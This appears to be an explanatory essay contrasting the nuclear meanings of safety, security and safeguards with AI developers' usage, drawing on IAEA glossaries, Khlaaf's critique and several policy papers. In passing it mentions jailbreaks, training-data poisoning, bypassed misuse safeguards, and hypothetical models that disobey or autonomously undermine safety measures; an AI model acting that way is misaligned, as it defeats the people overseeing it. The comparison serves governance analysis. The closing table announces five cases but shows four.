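# Safety, security and safeguards: how nuclear and AI usage differ

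## What safety, security and safeguards mean in nuclear regulation and at AI developers

The word "safeguards" has very different meanings in nuclear law and at AI developers. In nuclear law, it refers to the accounting and inspections that an international agency uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At AI developers, it mostly refers to the filters, usage rules and account bans that a company uses to stop its users from doing harm with a model.

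Nuclear regulators divide their protective work into safety, security and safeguards, known together as 3S. AI developers and governments use the same three words for AI, but with different meanings, which causes confusion when the two fields meet. Some writers now propose applying 3S to AI, and the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has criticised how AI developers use the word "safety". The terms "nuclear safeguards", for the verification of states, and "misuse safeguards", for the restraint of users, help distinguish the two senses of "safeguards".

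### The three nuclear terms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, issues safety standards and nuclear security guidance, and inspects nuclear facilities. In October 2022 it published two glossaries, one for safety and security and one for safeguards.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation risks. The harm is typically unintended, and the IAEA defines an accident as an unintended event, such as an operating error or equipment failure. At a power plant, safety means controlling the chain reaction, cooling the radioactive material and confining it. The operator, which is the organisation that holds or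 seeks authorisation to run the plant, is responsible for safety, and is overseen by a regulator with legal authority from the government.

The IAEA defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" involving nuclear or other radioactive material, or the associated facilities and activities. The adversary may be a thief or saboteur from outside, or an employee who abuses legitimate access. Barriers and guards slow intruders, while a "need to know" rule limits what any one insider can reach. Much of this work happens at the operator's site, but the state has to build the surrounding regime of laws, enforcement institutions, and systems for detecting and responding to attacks.

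The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines nuclear safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies that states keep the undertakings in their agreements with it. The harm is the spread of nuclear weapons, and the party under scrutiny is the state itself, whose laws and police enforce nuclear security. The state keeps records and files reports, but the IAEA verifies its compliance because a government cannot give other countries independent assurance about its own conduct.

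Safety and security overlap. In its safety and security glossary, the IAEA writes that there is "not an exact distinction" between the two as general terms. Security broadly deals with intentional acts, and safety with harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so sabotage that releases radiation falls under both. In its basic safety principles, the IAEA also counts malicious acts among the "incidents" whose risks safety has to address. Access controls, plant design and emergency plans serve both purposes, and the IAEA wants planners to make sure that safety and security measures don't interfere with each other, as could happen if a door locked to delay intruders also delayed a worker who needed to get out.

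The nuclear field has not entirely settled its own vocabulary either. In the safety standards, "detection" means that an instrument registers radiation, while in security guidance it means that somebody discovers and then confirms a security event. The first sign of such an event may be a tip-off, with no radiation involved. The IAEA labels the 2022 edition of its glossary "interim" and acknowledges that several terms, particularly in security, still need reconciling.

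A second qualification, more important for the comparison with AI, is that the IAEA places the security of nuclear material "for reasons relating to non-proliferation" outside both its safety standards and its Nuclear Security Series. Keeping plutonium away from a criminal gang is nuclear security, but keeping a government from making a bomb out of its own plutonium falls under nuclear safeguards, although in ordinary English it could also be called a security problem.

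The joint name, 3S, gained political backing in 2008, when the G8, a group of eight large industrial powers, met at Toyako in Hokkaido. Japan proposed the G8's *International Initiative on 3S-Based Nuclear Energy Infrastructure* (2008). More and more countries were considering nuclear power, for energy security and to limit climate change, and the G8 wanted newcomers to build safety, security and safeguards into their programmes. Its members credited the term to an IAEA document, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power*. They left each country responsible for 3S and offered help through shared practice, information exchanges and voluntary projects. Their text calls the third item "non-proliferation/safeguards", so "safeguards" clearly refers to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

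### How nuclear safeguards work

IAEA safeguards require a state's consent. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every party without nuclear weapons agrees to accept IAEA verification. It then signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a lighter arrangement, in which they offer a list of facilities and the IAEA selects from it.

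A state declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. The full safeguards procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover ore in a mine. States that have accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA access to more information and places, must also report on their uranium mines. Under a rule that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1992, a state provides design information for a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. The previous rule required this information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

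**Material accounting.** Operators record what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and the state sends reports to the IAEA. Analysts there compare the reports with the plant's records and draw up a balance for each period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

In a plant that handles powders and solutions, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement carries some error, and that error can conceal theft. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes overstating shipments and discards, understating receipts and production, and leaving stolen material to be counted as part of the unexplained difference. The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, the removal of a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up over a balance period.

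**Inspection.** Inspectors then compare the accounting records with the material. They count items, measure them, take samples for laboratory analysis, check seals and review surveillance recordings. They also take environmental samples and verify that the facility matches the design the state declared. They use several methods because a state might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrow material from another site during an inspection.

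In deciding how much missing material an inspection should be able to reveal, the IAEA plans around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. People often misquote the second figure as 25 kg of the uranium itself. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, so a significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment and about 28 kg at 90%. The figures allow for losses in processing and differ from critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

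The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components, and these estimates help determine how quickly the agency aims to detect a diversion. It estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

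The IAEA evaluates the evidence and reports its conclusions every year. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign of diverted material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The last requirement reflects a failure that became clear in the 1990s, when undeclared nuclear material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in some states with comprehensive agreements. Checking the declared sites more carefully would not have found them. The IAEA responded with a programme to verify whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The model text for additional protocols followed in 1997, and the first broader conclusion in 1999.

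The IAEA claims to provide credible but not absolute assurance, and it cannot physically stop a state from cheating. A government that wants the contents of a sealed container can break the seal, but the broken seal shows that somebody opened it. Nuclear safeguards raise the chance of early detection, which may deter cheating. If a state violates its agreement, the Board of Governors can act on the non-compliance.

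### The same words at AI developers

Among AI developers, "safety" is usually the broadest of the three terms. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covers security, safeguards, alignment and public policy. Anthropic uses "security" to mean preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and "safeguards" to mean preventing their dangerous use, both through its products and inside the company. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the values that people intend. The same four areas appear in the 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing severe risks, which made such roadmaps a requirement.

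On 28 May 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how its safety and security practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework deals with risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It groups the measures against all of these under "safety mitigations". OpenAI therefore treats a terrorist's use of a model to help make a pathogen as a safety problem, whereas nuclear regulators would first think of an intentional criminal act as a security matter.

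Of the three terms, "security" differs least in meaning between the two fields. The framework has a separate security chapter on protecting assets such as training data, customer data and model weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who copies them to run the model. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by several people before access, physical protection of buildings, and screening and monitoring of staff. A nuclear security officer would recognise most of these measures, including those against insider threats.

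Anthropic's Safeguards team is the clearest example of what AI developers do under the name of misuse safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team's work throughout a model's life. The team writes the usage policy and advises the model's trainers on which requests it should decline. Before release, the team tests whether Claude follows the policy. After release, classifiers built from versions of Claude monitor conversations for violations. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Staff can also warn users or close their accounts, and investigators look for patterns that appear only across multiple conversations.

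According to the same account, Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer and found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. In response, the company built new detection methods before launch and gave itself the option of switching the tool off for user accounts that showed signs of abuse. The team also does work that involves no wrongdoer, such as checking answers for political bias and, during the 2024 US election, adding a banner that sent voters to current information.

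For a definition, one has to turn to a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, first published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers to "prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models". The institute sorts them by function. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system entirely. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time, for instance as users invent new jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model produce what its misuse safeguards should block). Measures against model theft fall outside the document's scope, but the institute still calls them "security safeguards", using the word in its broader everyday sense.

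The terms overlap at the companies too. Anthropic (2023) first issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy* well before the four headings of 2026. In October 2024 the company was still describing "deployment safeguards" against misuse alongside "security safeguards", which ranged from controls on access to model weights to sweeps of its offices for listening devices. Even with a separate heading for alignment, safeguards and alignment still overlap. Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team to work on resistance to jailbreaks and on monitoring, "both for model misuse and misalignment". Misalignment concerns the model's own behaviour, which can be a problem even without an ill-intentioned user.

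OpenAI's usage is looser still, and its governance framework uses the word "safeguards" throughout without defining it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* included the security of research environments, the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research under a heading about strengthening safeguards. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed "blocking safeguards" separately from alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) and monitoring. The wording may change again, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is revising the *Preparedness Framework*, its main internal policy on severe risks. "Misuse safeguards" is therefore the most common meaning of the word at AI developers, but not the only one.

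### Who checks whom

Under nuclear safeguards, an outside body checks a state that controls a dangerous technology, whereas under misuse safeguards, the organisation that controls the technology restrains the people who use it. The IAEA's inspectors have no say over who buys electricity from a reactor, and Anthropic's classifiers check what customers write but not what Anthropic's management decides.

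The word "misuse" also has different meanings in the two fields. The IAEA uses it for something a state does. The agency's example is a government that secretly irradiates uranium targets in a reactor under nuclear safeguards, then removes them with the plutonium this produces. An inspector and an AI policy officer could discuss "safeguards against misuse" for some time before noticing that the inspector meant misuse by a government and the policy officer meant misuse by a customer using a chatbot.

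The methods also differ. Misuse safeguards mostly block misuse, as when models refuse requests, classifiers interrupt responses, or developers close accounts. Nuclear safeguards produce evidence for others to act on. A developer's statement that its misuse safeguards are strong may be true, but it gives no assurance about the developer's own conduct, which a diplomat with a nuclear background would expect the word "safeguards" to imply.

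AI developers also face some outside scrutiny. The AI Security Institute has tested the misuse safeguards of several models, and it advises developers to let third parties gather or review the evidence. In its five-step procedure, however, the developer sets the requirements, plans the measures, collects the evidence, schedules the reassessments and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA reserves that final judgement for itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement closer to inspection, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure environment on site for the work. OpenAI set up this pilot itself, whereas a state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds itself to accept the IAEA's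 verification.

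## The case that AI developers have changed the meaning of safety

Engineers of reactors, aircraft and weapons gave "safety" a stricter meaning long before AI developers used the word to cover misuse and alignment. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has made the most detailed case that the AI industry has displaced that meaning. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, separated alignment, safety and security. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, added the political charge that AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" have replaced established methods with weaker ones while keeping the established names. They call this practice "safety revisionism"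 and argue that it is most dangerous in military use.

### Safety as an engineer uses the word

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way, usually to protect people, the environment or assets. Engineers look for hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rate the risk of each by its likelihood and severity. Whether the system does what its builders want is a separate matter, which engineers handle through system requirements that specify what the system must do to satisfy the people it serves.

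On this view, alignment is a system requirement. It describes what people want from an AI system, which is for its goals and behaviour to match human values, but a system can meet it and still hurt someone. In Khlaaf's example of automated driving, engineers start with a requirement for what the car should do and derive from it a separate safety requirement to prevent collisions. A car that takes its passenger to the right address by the fastest route has done what the passenger wanted, but it may have endangered a cyclist on the way. The harm can come from the intention itself or from a failure in carrying it out. Khlaaf would therefore require a risk assessment and additional oversight however good a system's values seemed.

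Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world, especially from adversaries. By these definitions, a user who tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon creates a safety problem, because the harm runs from the system to the world. The IAEA's emphasis on intention would make it a security matter instead. Khlaaf allows some overlap, counting a security threat as one type of hazard that a safety assessment can cover.

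Safety in this sense also depends on the use. An automated car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf proposes that AI assessors borrow from automated driving the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. They would assess the risks of a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, covering the application, the people involved, the routes of attack and the groups at risk of discrimination. She argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without such limits, because it has too many possible uses.

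Much of what AI developers publish as safety work does not meet this standard. Capability evaluations measure what a model could do, such as help with a cyberattack. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that these evaluations can be useful when evaluators combine them with systematic safety thinking, and they regard misuse as an old concern, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. But a general capability evaluation does not examine how a particular system might fail in a particular setting. A developer who reports the result as "safety" implies the assurance that the word gives in aviation or nuclear power, where somebody has had to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Khlaaf warned in 2023 that using the word this way could create "a false sense of safety".

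### What a quantified target looks like

Khlaaf and Myers West use a table of Safety Integrity Levels to show what developers' frameworks lack. These levels set how reliably a protective function must work. A "demand" is an occasion when the function must act, such as a rise in pressure that should open a relief valve.

| Safety Integrity Level | Share of demands on which the function may fail | Risk reduction factor |
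|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 100,000 to 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10,000 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1,000 to 100 |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 10 |

The two number columns express the same thing:

risk reduction factor = 1 / probability of failure on demand

At level 4, the function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Suppose that dangerous pressure builds up in a tank once every ten years, and that the regulator tolerates one explosion in 20,000 years. The relief valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail on at most 0.05% of demands, which is level 3. The engineer can calculate the required level only after somebody has decided how often an explosion is tolerable.

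Engineers can measure how often a valve's parts fail at random. Software fails because of flaws in its design, so safety standards instead require more rigorous development methods for higher safety levels. Khlaaf concedes that this approach is also hard to apply to AI models, whose design determines how they learn but not what they learn. In 2023 she wrote that nobody could quantify the models' novel failures as engineers had done for control systems, and that many of the usual tools, such as formal verification, had no equivalent for machine learning.

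This concession makes the 2025 criticism harder to act on. Khlaaf and Myers West fault developers for offering no verifiable numbers, but according to Khlaaf's earlier account, nobody knew how to produce them for a large model. The two critics can still reply that developers who cannot estimate the risk should not claim that a model is safe enough for a weapon or a power station. They also insist that AI models in such roles must meet the same thresholds as other technology.

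### Safety cases and red-teaming

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Regulators often base approvals on safety cases. The engineers who write them trace how faults could lead to accidents. To counter confirmation bias, they can include "defeaters", which are claims that would undermine the argument if true. They take the tolerable level of risk as given and try to show that the system meets it.

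Khlaaf and Myers West quote a version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* that refers to "safety cases with red-team validation" and to a robustness target that the company bases on a safety case. They object that this reverses the procedure, because a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. DeepMind also treats the safety case as a mitigation, whereas engineers use it to explore hazards and show that the mitigations work.

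Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about "affirmative cases", in which a developer argues that its models will not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Developers have not specified what "undermine", "autonomously" and "catastrophe" mean, or what probability would be acceptable, so it is unclear what evidence would settle the claim. Khlaaf and Myers West object to the term "safety case" because it suggests to a defence official that the system meets established military standards. They do not object to structured arguments as such, and note that people also use the same notation for "assurance cases" about other goals.

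"Red-teaming" comes from security. In a cybersecurity exercise, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the word has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then uses to update the model. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name, since engineers use these terms for trying unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail.

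Her objection has grown stronger. In 2023 she accepted that AI red-teaming belongs to safety, because it explores harms from the model, but she considered it misnamed. Two years later, she and Myers West argued that it cannot support safety or security claims because it ignores the setting in which the harm would occur. For example, a hundred harmful answers from a chatbot show that it can fail, but not how often it would fail as a hospital triage assistant.

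### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Khlaaf and Myers West base their answer on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found probabilistic risk analysis. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. They read Starr as saying that a democratic society decides how much risk to tolerate, while technologists measure the risks. He regarded it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts make that decision.

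Khlaaf and Myers West also take from Starr the idea that harm can be weighed on an individual or a societal scale. On the individual scale, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, while a proportional calculation treats the two as equal. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democracies mix the two scales, whereas autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal one. They conclude that AI companies that choose their own thresholds, especially for military systems, are making a decision about acceptable deaths that belongs to the public.

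Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also suggested an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths per million people, which is roughly the routine risk of living. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his lower design target as 10⁻⁸, "0.1 deaths/yr/million", but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million. The abstract of Starr's article contains the same error. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a RAND review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, record the target as 10⁻⁸, so the deaths-per-million figure is probably the wrong one. They also doubted that a limit 10,000 times higher than the target would be very useful.

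The nuclear precedent is less clear-cut than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. Proposals differed by orders of magnitude but had equally plausible justifications. Starr, whom Khlaaf and Myers West cite on the limits of technologists' authority, was willing to leave a good deal to industry. By 1981 he worked at the Electric Power Research Institute. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, his proposal relied heavily on the industry's economic self-interest, since owners want to protect an expensive plant. The regulator would check on the companies and set rules for features that protect only the public, such as containment.

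The official goals, however, came from a public process. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982 and adopted goals for a trial period in 1983. Under one goal, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that people near a plant already face. The NRC left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Its goals are thus a precedent for numerical limits on AI accidents, but not on deliberate misuse, which much of AI developers' safety work aims to prevent.

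### What Khlaaf does and does not attack

The 2025 paper criticises AI companies, "AI safety" organisations and the governments that adopt their methods for military or critical systems. One government example is Task Force Lima, a US Department of Defense group that assessed generative AI through capability evaluations instead of established safety procedures. Khlaaf and Myers West do not criticise attempts to map 3S onto AI, and they treat nuclear risk analysis as a model to follow. In a report on plans to fast-track nuclear power for AI, Guerra and Khlaaf use "safety", "security" and "safeguards" in their nuclear senses.

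Khlaaf and Myers West also object to ranking security above safety, because failures in one cause failures in the other. If personal data ends up in a military model, for example, an adversary may be able to use it for surveillance and targeting. They quote US Vice President JD Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for "reliable power plants" in the same passage of a speech. Safety engineering is supposed to deliver reliability, and they blame the AI industry's use of "safety" for making the word sound like an obstacle to it.

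She continued the argument in later statements. The programme note for a June 2026 podcast episode, Computer Says Kill's *The AI Safety Circus*, says she believes the industry is redefining and shrinking an established field, and the note calls the industry's "safety benchmarks" a sham. The AI Now Institute also lists a press feature in which she separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction.

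She has also criticised a misuse safeguard, Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons questions. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she called it "security theater", arguing that it is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That argument applies to secrets, but a model might also help someone build a weapon by gathering and explaining published material.

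Khlaaf and Myers West cite evidence for some of the harms they describe. Researchers they cite have bypassed models' misuse safeguards, poisoned training data and extracted private data from models. They also cite press reports that the Israeli military used AI models to help select targets in Gaza despite faulty transcription and translation of intercepted communications. According to these reports, the military also estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data without accounting for children who had no phone.

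They argue that the changed vocabulary leads officials to approve unsafe systems, but they name no system that an official approved after misreading the term "safety case". They cite one more cautious official, the US Navy's chief information officer, who advised against using commercial models in operations. They also rely on argument to predict that lower thresholds will weaken the United States against China and spread to civilian infrastructure, although they point out that military and civilian safety standards influence each other.

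### The case for a broader meaning

Other writers want "AI safety" to cover more than it does now. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reach this definition by asking which concept would be best to have, not just how people use the term today. They write that many AI safety researchers would accept the definition if asked but do not apply it consistently.

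The definition includes alignment and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. It also includes work on bias, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power, which AI safety researchers have often treated as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that concentrating on catastrophes from future systems leaves out too much, as does treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the field's boundaries matter because they affect who works together, which research gets taken seriously and which experts politicians listen to.

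Khlaaf's version of safety engineering is broader than this criticism suggests. Her 2023 scheme requires assessors to consider discrimination, privacy and consent, and she shares Harding and Kirk-Giannini's discomfort with a focus on speculative catastrophes. They differ over red-teaming, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as a test in which the attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities closely match the conditions of deployment. Such a test would supply some of the context that Khlaaf and Myers West find missing.

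The main disagreement is over alignment and general capability tests, and separating research from products resolves part of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research by its aim, while Khlaaf asks what somebody has demonstrated about a particular system. A project to make models more honest can count as AI safety research without showing that any model is safe enough to help select military targets. If a developer cites such research as a reason to use a model for that purpose, the broad definition offers no way to judge the claim. Khlaaf's approach does, because it requires evidence that the risk in that use stays below a limit the developer did not set.

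## Whether the three nuclear terms have counterparts in AI

Khlaaf's dispute with AI developers is mainly about one nuclear term. Very few people have attempted the larger task of finding AI counterparts for all three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and groups them by problem: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Many of these works discuss the IAEA or the regulation of reactors, but Hatz describes none that explains in turn what safety, security and safeguards would each mean for AI.

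"3S" and "AI" do appear together in a separate literature on AI tools in the nuclear industry. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, list tools for designing reactor cores, planning maintenance and running reactors with few or no human operators, and ask how these could affect a plant's safety, security and nuclear safeguards. The terms keep their nuclear meanings because the hazard is still the plant. Their scope still varies slightly, as Verma and Williams count preventing military use by terrorist organisations as part of nuclear safeguards, whereas the IAEA would treat terrorists as a nuclear security problem.

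Writers who apply nuclear categories to AI models usually either keep only two of the three terms or borrow the IAEA's verification methods without the rest of the scheme.

### Safety and security as separate aims

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue that people who manage AI risk need to pursue safety and security explicitly. Like Khlaaf, they say that safety protects the surroundings from the AI system, while security protects the system from malicious people. Safety work mostly deals with accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. People working on security assume an opponent who wants the system to fail and may, for instance, plant false examples in its training data.

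The two kinds of threat call for different reasoning. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so engineers can estimate their frequency from past data. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods when a defence improves. Qi and colleagues express the difference as two optimisation problems, which in words are:

safety: choose the model with the lowest average loss over the inputs it is likely to meet

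security: choose the model with the lowest maximum loss that an attacker can cause

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. Ordinary users will rarely come across that input, so the average loss, which measures how far the model's output departs from the intended one, is small. An attacker who has found the input can make the model fail every time. Security researchers therefore tend to reject a defence after a single successful attack, even if the defence prevents many accidents. Safety and security can also conflict, since training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

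The fourth difference Qi and colleagues describe is governance. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk management rules for the safety of medical devices, but it had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity as well, and Congress legislated on this in 2022. The distinction between safety and security may also affect who pays for harm. A US court could hold a company liable for releasing a model with no guardrails at all. But if the company followed best practice and a user got past the guardrails, the attack might break the causal link between the company and the harm.

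As evidence that AI developers neglected security, Qi and colleagues counted words in a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, none of them referring to the security of AI. A word count is a crude measure, and developers have since given security its own chapters and teams. But the count illustrates a risk that worries Qi and colleagues. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules that they intend to cover attacks, while officials who know the narrower meaning write rules that leave attacks out.

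Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent alone. Safety concerns unintended harm, and security concerns deliberate attacks. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect changes caused by noise. But an attacker could alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so guarding against deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

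The example works well because an eavesdropper, unlike noise, has intentions, but chatbot users are harder to sort. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which people type hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and a developer who sees only the text may not be able to tell them from criminals. Intent is easier to judge after an investigation than at the moment an answer must be blocked or allowed.

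### Leaving out nuclear safeguards

In *Safety is not Enough*, Irma Argüello (2025) also separates unintended failures from intentional misuse, but she considers safeguards as well and rejects the term. She chairs the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, a non-profit in Buenos Aires, and has taken part in several international expert groups on nuclear security.

Argüello's main concern is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company can monitor, update or shut down a model it hosts, but it can't do this for copies on other people's hardware. She compares model weights to the fissile core of a bomb, which is hard to obtain even though the design has been known for decades. She notes that the comparison fails on scarcity, because weights, unlike fissile material, are easy to copy.

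Nuclear proliferation has its own treaty and inspectors. Argüello decides against a similar separate layer for AI proliferation. Because the spread of powerful models does not yet break any legal commitment, she treats it as a way security threats arise. She also objects to the inequality of the nuclear system, which places the heavier verification duties on states without nuclear weapons. She warns that copying nuclear safeguards could bring that inequality into AI governance.

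This objection applies more to unequal obligations than to verification, since a treaty could subject every party to the same inspections. Argüello wants enforceable international norms, and she wants governments to agree on thresholds before a dangerous capability spreads. Each government would then want to know whether the others were complying, which it could not learn from measures against malfunctions or criminals. Moving the spread of models under "security" is also a problem, because she complains that states have long treated nuclear security as a sovereign matter, and by her own account this is where they most resist outside scrutiny.

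### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which of the IAEA's working methods could be useful for governing AI, but not whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She reviews 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. These tools draw on what states report, what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and other material such as news and scientific articles. The agency compares these three streams of information, so a false declaration would have to match the other evidence to go undetected.

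For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent in model development and in compute, the hardware and processing power behind models. She then considered how complex the equivalent would be, whether it would require cooperation between countries, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and whether introducing it would take about a year or much longer. She discussed three tools in detail.

A database of open sources is highly feasible for AI. The IAEA's Open Source Information System searches the web for nuclear keywords and refreshes its collection twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents, research papers and chip shipping records. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company.

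Voluntary reporting has medium feasibility. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, known cases of misuse and specific results from red-teaming. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, although the threat of legislation might encourage them.

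Nuclear facilities must list all their nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. Data centres could similarly declare their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in confidence to a central authority. The feasibility of such a hardware inventory is low, because no such authority exists and it would need the power to compel companies to report.

The ratings are one specialist's judgement. Tools are rated less feasible the closer they come to a compulsory declaration that an outsider can check, which is the core of nuclear safeguards. The tool rated most feasible plays a supporting role at the IAEA, where analysts use open sources to check what states have declared, whereas analysts using an AI database would have only voluntary statements to check.

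Even a complete hardware inventory would reveal less than a nuclear one. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. They add that hardware controls may do little to contain a model once its developer has released the weights. Hatz also cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could become about as manageable as in successful nuclear agreements if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

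### Five cases under three vocabularies

For illustration only, the table below sorts five cases by the IAEA's tests, by AI developers' vocabulary, and by the framework of Qi and colleagues. The IAEA's definitions apply to nuclear and other radioactive material, so the second column applies them by analogy, based on whether somebody acted with intent and whether that actor was a state breaking an undertaking.

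| Case | The IAEA's tests | AI developers' vocabulary | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A user jailbreaks a model to get advice on weapons | Security | Misuse safeguards, usually as part of safety | Security for the broken guardrail, safety for any harm that follows |
| A thief copies model weights | Security | Security | Security |
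| A model disobeys with no attacker present | Safety | Alignment or loss of control | Safety |
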